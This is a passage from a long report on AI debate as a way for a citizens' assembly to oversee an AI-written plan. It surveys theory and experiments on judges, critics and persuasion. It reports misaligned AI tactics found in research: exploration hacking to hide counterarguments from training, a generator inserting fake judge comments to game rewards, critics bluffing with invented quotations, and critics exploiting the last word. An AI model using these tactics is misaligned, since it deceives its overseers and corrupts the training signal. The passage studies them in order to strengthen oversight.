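
*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of an obfuscated argument from number theory, taken from the researcher Beth Barnes. The defender claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Both systems know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and no published method would find them in a reasonable time. The defender divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. The challenger knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, and the defender may not know either. Obfuscated arguments also appeared, unplanned, in early debate experiments.

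Changing the judge's instructions doesn't solve the problem. A judge told to accept any argument that nobody can refute will accept obfuscated arguments, but telling the judge to reject an argument whenever the challenger insists there must be a flaw somewhere would defeat sound arguments too.

### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy is to stop splitting claims and make the defender write out its complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. This method, doubly-efficient debate, comes from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The honest side can now win with limited computing power, since the challenger can check the written steps one by one. The defender can't complete an argument for the false claim about the 600-digit number, because it would have to write out more divisions than there are atoms in the observable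 universe.

The guarantee covers only questions that have a complete argument of manageable length, and it still assumes that people judge each step correctly. For software, the defender would have to explain how and why every piece of code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. A superintelligence might be able to explain the ageing plan's pension rules that thoroughly. Such an explanation is harder to imagine for the claim that families will adapt well to longer lives.

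### Asking for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which dates from 2025, keeps the splitting but no longer requires the challenger to find the flaw. It works like this:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong.
4. The prover says whether that probability is too high or too low, and splits the subclaim further.
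5. This repeats until the subclaim is small enough for a person to judge.

In each round, the prover earns a reward if it correctly predicts whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low, and the size of the reward depends on how far off they are. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1 and the prover gains little. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.01.

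But an estimator could use the same method against a sound argument, by casting a little doubt on every part of it. So the protocol works only for arguments that can withstand small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call these arguments stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of changing. A low *ρ* means the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on any one subclaim.

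For example, a defender might argue that a drug works because 66 of 99 studies support it, and a majority is enough. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. If 17 of them fail at random, each has a 26 percent chance of failing, so *ρ* is about 4. But if the conclusion needs all 99 steps of an argument to hold, a single failure overturns it. If one step fails at random, each has a 1 in 99 chance of failing, so *ρ* is 99.

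The main theorem has two parts. If the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up and its argument is stable, honesty earns it an average reward of at least

1 / *ρ*ᵈ⁺¹

where *d* is the number of times the debate splits a claim. And for any strategy the prover settles on, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / *ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*

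where *η* is a small margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. This second part doesn't need stability. A true but unstable argument can therefore lose, though a false one can't win on average. That is a sensible way for an assembly's safeguard to fail, if it doesn't fail too often.

The theorem assumes that the human verdict at the end is right. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the bound on its work grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, so splits have to be small. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and the procedure it uses to build one needs the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. The guarantee is an average over many questions, which makes it more useful for training than for deciding one vote. An earlier version of the theorem contained an error, which three new co-authors found and fixed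 by changing the definition of stability.

Most mathematical proofs are unstable because a single wrong step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the debate protocol for less exact subclaims, such as those about what a body of medical evidence shows.

### How far random checks can go

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. The defender splits its claim into subclaims and answers each one. If the challenger can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to those answers, the defender loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, weighted by how much the conclusion depends on it, and the debate continues there. The challenger needs to understand the argument's structure but doesn't need to know which part is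 false.

If the defender's original claim is false, each pick lands on another false subclaim with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*. After *d* picks, the judge therefore exposes the falsehood with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. This makes an enormous difference between two arguments of similar size:

| Argument | Final steps | *ρ* | *d* | Guaranteed chance of exposing a false claim in one debate |
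|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step must hold, with 20 splits into two | 1,048,576 | 2 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| A majority must hold, with three splits into 99 and 66 parts in favour each time | 970,299 | about 4 | 3 | 1 in 64 |

About 190 debates of the second kind would expose a false claim 95 percent of the time. For the first kind, the protocol is no better than checking every step.

Unlike the prover-estimator result, this guarantee holds for each individual question, and each side's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn what people would decide is to ask them. This limit does not apply to the pension debate, because the challenger can find the mistake by arithmetic, without asking anyone.

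### Whether systems would learn to be honest

Even if a winning honest strategy exists, training might never find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that don't know in advance what will convince the judge and see only the verdict after each debate.

In one constructed case, the same question recurs, with two possible answers and two possible arguments. If the defender uses the strong argument, the judge reaches the right answer whatever the challenger replies. If the defender uses the weak one, the judge adopts the challenger's reply. A defender that starts at random has a one in four chance of combining the wrong answer with the weak argument. If the challenger then happens to agree, the defender wins, has no incentive to change, and keeps giving the wrong answer forever.

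A challenger might agree because a common way of scoring debates gives it no reason to disagree. In the worst case, it loses every round whatever it does, so every strategy scores equally well. Lechner and colleagues suggest penalising the challenger only for losses it could have avoided. With this change, the defender makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long training lasts.

Even with that scoring, they construct another case in which competing debaters can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters would make at most one mistake. This is awkward for a method built on competition, but the cooperative version assumes that both systems already aim to give correct answers, which debate is not supposed to require.

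Their result on mistaken verdicts is more worrying. Suppose a system would make *d* mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, and the real judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning of this kind, where the system sees the correct answers with a few errors, the extra mistakes grow roughly in proportion to *k*. In some debate problems, they grow with *k* × *d*, because the system never sees the correct answer and a wrong verdict can mislead it for many rounds. These examples were built to show what can go wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often it would.

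### Judges who make predictable mistakes

A judge's high overall accuracy limits the damage from random mistakes but gives little protection against predictable ones. If she gets 99.99 percent of steps right, an argument with 1,048,576 steps contains about 105 that she would get wrong, but a debate would seldom end on one of them by chance. If a dishonest challenger can predict which steps those are, however, it can choose its 20 disputes so that the debate ends on one of them, and beat an honest defender.

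Belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true, is one likely source of predictable mistakes. Irving and colleagues worry that a system could open with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Style can matter too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that tricks such as jargon and padding moved human judges towards whichever side used them.

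The assembly could have many members judge each debate and take a majority vote. If 99 members judge independently and each is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. But if a misleading argument lowers each member's accuracy to 45 percent, the majority is right only about 16 percent of the time. Adding members who share this weakness would lower the majority's accuracy further.

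A jury whose members make different mistakes is harder to exploit. An argument that frightens people with elderly parents may not frighten a 20-year-old, and an actuary may notice a false pension figure that a nurse would miss. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Its judges tended to give up correct minority views in uniform panels but not in diverse ones. Variety wouldn't help with mistakes that nearly everyone makes, such as confusing a small risk with no risk. Buhl and colleagues suggest handling those by letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong.

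### From debate to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and has trained through debate. It depends on four claims:

| Claim | Main support | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to debate almost as well as it can | Further training brings little improvement | The system may have avoided strategies it didn't want training to reinforce |
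| A system that debates this well is almost always correct | A theorem about the debate protocol, and reliable human judgements | People may make systematic mistakes, and real arguments may not be stable |
| The system stays this accurate in use | Debate training continues while the system works | Training corrects mistakes only after they happen |
| The remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster | The system works in an isolated data centre that staff regularly reset | A single mistake might do great harm in another setting |

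The argument depends on all four claims being true. If each had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would have only about a 66 percent chance of being true together. Buhl and colleagues say the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

They single out the first weakness, known as exploration hacking, as a major gap. For example, a system might never try a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training can't reward a move the system never makes, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. They also expect human judgement to be among the hardest links to secure, and they have no evidence yet for stability.

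To support the second claim, they imagine a process too large to run, which explores every argument and counterargument and asks a person to judge the last step of each one. Debate should give nearly the same answers as this process, and the process should nearly always be right. But even this process could go wrong if a word changed its meaning between subclaims. In the ageing plan, "safe" might mean "no deaths in the trial" in one place and "no deaths over a lifetime" in another. A judge who saw only one of these last steps wouldn't notice the change, and prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent it.

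Experiments so far support only some of these claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, tests whether debate helps a weaker judge recognise correct answers in subjects where people can verify them. The last two claims also don't apply well to the assembly. Although a company can retrain a research system after a few bad papers, a country can't undo a harmful treatment that millions of people have already taken.

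### When the question is about values

All of these theorems assume a judge who answers the small questions correctly. An answer about a pension can be checked against a record. But when a member is asked whether it is fair to make a 40-year-old wait, her considered answer may be part of what makes one option right for her. The theory also requires the small answers to exist before the debate begins and to stay the same whichever path it takes, so debate may not be easier here, even though she can hardly be wrong about her own considered values. She might reject a lottery after an exchange about people close to death, and accept one after an exchange about young parents. Two debates on the same question could then give opposite verdicts, although neither contained a lie to refute.

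Answers to small questions about values may not add up to an answer to a large one either. Subtotals can just be added, and Irving and colleagues say that breaking a question into parts works perfectly when the parts combine this simply. But a member could accept each of 20 modest changes to working life and still reject the country those changes would produce together, and she would have no rule for deciding which of her answers to change. Each of the 100 members also has their own values, so systems trained on majority verdicts would learn what the majority finds convincing.

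Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate might not work for complex moral questions, especially when people's moral views were wrong to begin with. They suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, and testing whether longer debates reduce the bias. This could work where people agree on a standard. A member who ranks two otherwise identical patients differently because one has a foreign name will probably accept that she made a mistake. But there is no comparable standard for choosing between a lottery and treating the oldest first.

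Debate can still help with value questions by exposing false beliefs and contradictions. If a member supports treating the oldest first because she thinks it would save the most lives, a challenger can dispute that. If she also voted for giving everyone an equal chance, it can ask which of the two principles she wants to keep. The organisers could repeat the debate a week later with the speakers in the opposite order. She has probably settled on her answer if it stays the same, but if it changes, it mostly depended on who spoke last.

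### Which parts of the ageing plan end in a check

The assembly could sort the disputed claims by asking where a debate about each one would end:

| Claim | Where the debate would end | What the judge could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's pensions will cost the stated amount | One person's pension | Work it out from her record and the plan's rule |
| Most trials found that the treatment slows heart disease | One trial | Check the report with a doctor's help |
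| The treatment kills fewer than ten people per million | One patient's cause of death | Rely on a doctor's finding, which may be uncertain |
| Births will stay within the limit for a century | An assumption about how many 90-year-olds will want children | Compare it with evidence that hardly exists yet |
| The oldest should get the treatment first | A choice between two people who both need it | Say which person she would choose, and why |

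The first two claims suit debate well because the pension dispute can be reduced to arithmetic, and the claim about heart disease is stable if most trials clearly support it.

The claim about deaths looks just as factual but is much harder to debate. Suppose the plan reports two deaths among a million patients. Eight hidden deaths would make the claim false, but a random check would find one of them only about once in 125,000 tries. The debate would work only if the challenger could tell which records were wrong, so the organisers should give the challenger access to hospital and death records that the plan's author doesn't control.

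Forecasts of births also usually include chance events, and Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest system could choose those events so that each one looked plausible but the overall result was extremely unlikely. For example, it might assume slightly fewer births than expected every year for a century. The challenger could show that this forecast doesn't settle the question by presenting another plausible one with a very different result, but a dishonest challenger could use the same method against a reasonable forecast.

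For such claims, Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a system that says it doesn't know and successfully defends that answer. The best outcome of the debate about births might be that neither system can justify a forecast beyond 30 years. That would help the assembly decide how long its first limit on births should last.

The debate over treating the oldest first ends with a choice between two patients, perhaps an 85-year-old and a 40-year-old with a failing heart. The systems can argue about how long each would live without the treatment, and a doctor can check their figures. The member then has to choose which patient to treat first.

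## What experiments show about debate and its judges

Real judges make mistakes, but the theorems about debate mostly assume they don't. To measure how much debate helps real judges, researchers mostly use questions whose answers they know and count how often the judge is right. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The consultant typically has to defend a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50 percent.

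### Early experiments with hidden texts

The first experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Two studies in 2022 tried short debates written by people and found that they did not significantly improve judges' accuracy (described in Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*).

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports more success with longer debates. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not, and could show the judge short quotations that software verified as genuine. Judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent with consultancy. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest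 debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might not do. In consultancy, 52 percent of the mistakes came from the consultant obscuring the evidence, which a better consultant would probably do more effectively. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got clearer results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again using stories the judges could not see. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without one, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that judges were also more accurate when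 the models had trained to win debates.

Debate looks better in experiments that hide the text from the judge. A judge who hasn't read the story can do little more than guess, so almost any genuine quotation helps her. She gets quotations from both sides in a debate but from only one in a consultancy. Some of debate's benefit therefore comes from supplying evidence that she could also get by reading the story.

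Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, science and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the judge couldn't see the source text, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, though it didn't beat letting the judge read the text. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over answering alone. The researchers add that consultancy is probably easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer so often.

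They also let the AI choose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, as a consultant, it convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often. This setup is closer to the assembly's situation, since the AI that wrote the ageing plan would be defending its own conclusions.

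The assembly is partly like a judge who can't see the text, because nobody can read a plan of many thousands of pages before the vote. A debate would be useful even if it only pointed members to the right page. But members would also have to judge reasoning they could not easily follow, and experiments with short stories don't test that very well.

### People judging debates about unfamiliar science

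A team led by Maria Victoria Carro ran a larger test with human judges, published in October 2026 as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. No information was hidden from the judges, but they knew little about the subject. The researchers wrote ten pairs of statements about each of ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each pair had one true statement and one false one.

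Each judge first said what she believed about the general subject, such as whether supersonic aircraft have ever existed. The researchers kept the numbers of judges with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal to see whether debate corrected mistakes or created them. Each judge then chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each had three turns of at most 100 words.

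The study includes 507 human judgments across five experiments, but each result depends on a much smaller number:

| Procedure | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
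| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, which is good evidence that reading a debate corrected more mistakes than it caused. But after reading the debate, 57.6 percent were right, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 67 percent.

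The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Afterwards it was about nine points ahead, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups this small. The consultancy group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while its accuracy stayed about the same. This may be the more useful finding for an assembly, because members who talk to a single AI adviser might feel much better informed without becoming more accurate.

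People who began with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20 to 44.4 percent. They were still wrong more often than right.

The researchers also asked whether a debate about one question would help judges with another question on the same subject. They conclude that the benefit seems to transfer, because judges scored about the same on both questions. But accuracy on the related question was not significantly above chance (*p* = 1.0, the highest possible value, after correction for the number of tests). The comparison was also too imprecise to show that judges did equally well on both, since the true difference could have been 13 points or more in either direction. An assembly shouldn't assume that members who have heard a debate about pensions will judge the next pension claim any better.

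### Voting, discussion and AI judges

Voting produced the highest accuracy. The researchers afterwards put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted the answers each person had given before any discussion. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the result from 62.5 to 65.3 percent, a difference of only two groups out of 72. Across the debate and discussion experiments, judges were right 61 percent of the time overall, but 74 percent of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

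The weighted vote was right 65.3 percent of the time on average. It was right 86 percent of the time in groups where most members had begun with the right general belief, but 44 percent of the time where most had begun with the wrong one.

Discussing a debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one experiment, people read a debate and then talked in small groups for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. A discussion with two AI models raised accuracy from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which was not significant either.

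Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. When the researchers didn't assign them beliefs, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that could have been chance. When the researchers gave the judges right or wrong beliefs to start from, some commercial models improved and others barely changed, while the small open models lost 8 to 11 points on average, depending on the method. Seven AI judges were no more accurate than three. Making three copies of the same model reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent.

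The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to gain than the human judges and could still be talked out of a right answer. But the questions were hard only because they were unfamiliar, and none required a long chain of reasoning. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts verify them.

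### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for a way to predict whether debate would help. They studied debate as a source of reward, where the judge's verdicts would determine which answers a model learns to give. One model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. A critic then commented on the answer and could agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, decided whether the answer was correct.

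One study tested five pairings of debater and judge, giving equal weight to how well judges recognised right answers and how well they recognised wrong ones. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. One of the gains shrank to seven points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

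The successful pairings were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In those pairings, the judges did some checking of their own in more than 90 percent of the correct verdicts from full debates that the researchers reviewed. In one unsuccessful pairing, adding a critic cut that rate from 82 to 31 percent, apparently because the judge relied on the critic instead of checking.

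A superintelligent critic would easily be better than members at spotting wrong answers. Members would have more trouble meeting the other condition, because they can check only what they can follow. In the successful pairings, the judges ended up about as accurate as the critic, so a critic that deliberately misled them could do a lot of damage.

The critic's opening comment produced nearly all the benefit. Judges gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases whether or not they also read the rebuttals. A second consultant did not help in the same way, at least on programming problems, because it only added another argument for an answer. These findings come from five pairings, which the researchers acknowledge are too few to establish a general rule. But they suggest trying one independent critique before running a longer debate.

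The size of the capability gap matters too. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured it with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If a judge has rating *J* and the debaters have rating *D*, the judge's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400))

A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91 percent. But a model's general ability may not directly predict how well it debates or judges, so the researchers rated each model separately in those roles. In their main test, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge, which is encouraging. In another of the four tests, neither skill changed much with general capability.

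They then estimated how well debate would work in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The chain works only if every step succeeds. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the last system, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 percent, and it was lower when the last system was stronger. The estimate assumes that the debaters oppose each other and don't cooperate to deceive the judge. It also extends trends from models available in 2025, so it is a rough warning about large gaps and doesn't show how an assembly would fare against a superintelligence.

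### Training with a critic

Training puts more pressure on the judge than a single debate does. A model that sees thousands of verdicts can learn which mistakes the judge makes. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge scores a model's answers, this often leads to reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent it. They used difficult competition-style maths problems and trained a model from Google's Gemini family as follows:

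1. In the role of generator, the model writes a solution.
2. In the role of critic, the same model reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge, which stays frozen throughout training, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest.

If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the generator gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The judge could solve only about 67 percent of new problems on its own. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run when those answers determined the rewards.

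| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between using the judge alone and using the true answers. That gain was still small, at two percentage points, and the researchers consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add fake comments from the judge or the critic to its solutions, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of them contained such comments. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

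With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same for much longer, and the generator stayed accurate. This would be valuable in subjects where nobody has the answers, because developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

The result depended on word limits for the critic. In preliminary runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think critics would exploit the judge's flaws without some such restriction. But a limit may also leave an honest critic no room to explain a subtle mistake.

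Telling the critic to be honest made little difference. Its usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions and mention only serious errors, but it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. Late in training, it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic told to make the strongest possible case against the solution. It pointed out some real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled about the wording of the problem.

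The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore help when the judge is weak, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests without training.

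The experiment included only three training runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with true answers. The researchers say their statistics overstate the certainty of the two-point gain because several attempts at the same problem are not independent. They don't fully understand why the critic helped. The experiment also covered only mathematics, where a final answer is either right or wrong.

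Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, got a less reassuring result from a similar experiment. The solutions also became more accurate, and when the judge was weak, they improved more with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to say at first that a solution seemed correct and then attack it in its final turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

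Wells and colleagues mainly blame two of their rules, which rewarded the critic for every rejection and always gave it the last word. Kenton and colleagues' critic had the same two advantages, so these rules don't always ruin the judge's verdicts. The two experiments differed in many other ways, including word limits, models and problem difficulty. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, which left it less to learn from honest criticism. Wells and colleagues report only one random seed for each version, so their experiment can't settle which difference mattered.

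In both experiments, the solutions improved even though critics used dishonest tactics. That may be acceptable to a developer who will only use the solutions. An assembly watching the debate itself would have to listen to the critic, so it would need the critic to be much more honest.

A smaller experiment also suggests that a critic helps. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) let a model make up to 20 attempts at each of ten programming problems and kept the attempt the judge scored highest. Without a critic, this made the judge more approving but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed the effect, and optimising the critic in the same way did not significantly improve results further.

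### Claims that people already have opinions about

Many members would arrive at the assembly with firm views on medicine or pensions, unlike people judging a debate about mirror-image molecules. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. The claims were controversial, but scientific papers supported a true or false answer to each. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views of the pandemic and half were sceptics. They could question the AI debaters during three rounds.

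Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 sessions. Over the same number of consultancy sessions, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. The difference was clearest among people with mainstream views, who improved from 64 to 71 percent with debate and dropped from 63 to 56 percent with consultancy. Sceptics improved with both methods, and debate's 4.7-point advantage among them was not statistically significant.

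A single persuasive AI can easily mislead people who were right to begin with. In the consultancies, judges who started with the correct answer kept it only 49 percent of the time when the consultant argued against it. The judges' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 in debates. In consultancies they scored 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50 percent" every time.

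These results are more encouraging than those from the unfamiliar science questions, but each person judged several debates, and GPT-4o was much less capable than the systems an assembly would face. The results are also about facts, whereas a member who wants the oldest treated first may not be making a mistake that a debate could correct.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four AI models 300 questions about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They repeated each question several times in different words and kept the 145 on which all four models gave stable answers. They treated those answers as the models' beliefs, though they admit this is a weak measure. The models then argued for and against these beliefs in front of an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

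All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. That would be useful for settling factual questions, but on a moral question it gives the side the model happens to favour an advantage unrelated to what members want. If both debaters were copies of a model that preferred a lottery for the ageing treatment, the case for treating the oldest first would probably be argued less persuasively.

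But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told what the models believed, it rated the arguments that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. So an argument's apparent quality may be a poor guide to whether it will persuade. An AI judge's own opinions can affect both this result and the earlier one, and there were no human judges for comparison.

Before some debates, the researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model, and asked the model to choose a side. The models often chose the side the judge seemed to favour over the one they believed. When they had no description of the judge, they rarely chose to argue against their beliefs.

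Speaking order mattered too. When one debater could read the other's latest statement before replying, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six match-ups. Even so, the judge chose the same answer in 84 to 86 percent of repeated debates on a question, regardless of who argued for it, which suggests that its own opinion strongly influenced its verdicts. Since these questions had no agreed answers, the study can't show whether debate improved any verdict.

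### Judges and rules for the assembly

The organisers should not give members only one AI adviser on disputed facts. In experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, human judges did worse with a single adviser than with a debate. An adviser can also make judges more confident without making them more accurate. At a minimum, an independent critic should comment on each important claim by the plan's author.

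It is less clear whether the assembly needs full debates. The organisers could ask volunteers to judge claims that experts have already settled, randomly giving each volunteer the relevant pages, a single critique or a full debate. This would show whether debate helps more than the simpler options. They should also track whether people check the critic's claims, since a critic that makes members stop checking could leave them worse off.

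Members should write down their own answer and their confidence before hearing any arguments, and vote privately before discussing the claim. Discussion may help them understand one another, but there is no sign that it would make their factual verdicts more accurate. The organisers can use the first answers to form panels whose members don't all start with the same belief. If nearly everyone starts with the same false belief, regrouping them won't fix that, and the claim needs an outside expert.

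Giving more weight to confident members' votes might help slightly on questions of fact. It would be wrong on questions of value, because a member who is torn between her parents' lives and her children's prospects should not lose part of her vote for admitting it. AI judges should not replace members on either kind of question. They could help sort through minor factual claims, but only after doing well on similar claims with known answers.

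The rules for debaters should assume that they will try to win. Both sides should get the same short word limit, and software should check every quotation against the plan. Final statements should be simultaneous so that neither side gets the last word. The debaters should not learn which members are judging them or what those members believe. If 150 words are too few to explain a mistake in the pension model, the critic could name the page and line and let an economist look at it.

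For a question of values, the organisers should use two different models and swap their sides for half of the members. Suppose one model argues for a lottery in front of 50 members and for treating the oldest first in front of the other 50. If both groups vote for whichever side that model defended, its skill probably decided the result, and the assembly should vote again using plain written arguments.

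Even at the 70 percent accuracy of Rahman and colleagues' judges, three in ten factual verdicts would be wrong, which is far too many for a claim such as "the treatment kills fewer than ten people per million". The assembly could still learn from a debate which hospital records are in dispute, and a doctor with no stake in the plan could then read them.

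## Measuring and limiting how far the AI moves people's views

Before they vote, members will spend many hours with AI systems that explain the plan and argue about it. Some members will change their minds, and the organisers need to know how much of that change the AI caused. Researchers have measured this for current models in tens of thousands of conversations, so the assembly could use their method.

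### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with an AI, and then rate the statement again. The AI argues for one side, except with a randomly assigned control group, where it chats about something unrelated. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings after the conversation, in percentage points.

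Suppose two groups both start at 40 out of 100 in their support for using a lottery to decide who gets the ageing treatment first. One group talks with an AI that favours the lottery and ends at 55. The control group chats about gardening and ends at 43. The AI's effect is 12 points, not 15, because the control group's support rose by three points without it. Random assignment matters because people who chose to talk to the AI might have been changing their minds anyway.

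People often change their opinions even when nobody is arguing against them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a small study of 83 people, 59 percent of those whose chatbot opposed their opinion changed it, but so did 31 percent of those with a balanced chatbot and 33 percent of those whose chatbot agreed with them.

The choice of control conversation also affects what the score means. If the control group chats about gardening, the score includes the effect of everything people learned from the AI, including true and useful facts. To find out what effect the conversation has beyond the facts, organisers would have to give the control group the same facts in writing.

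### What the score leaves out

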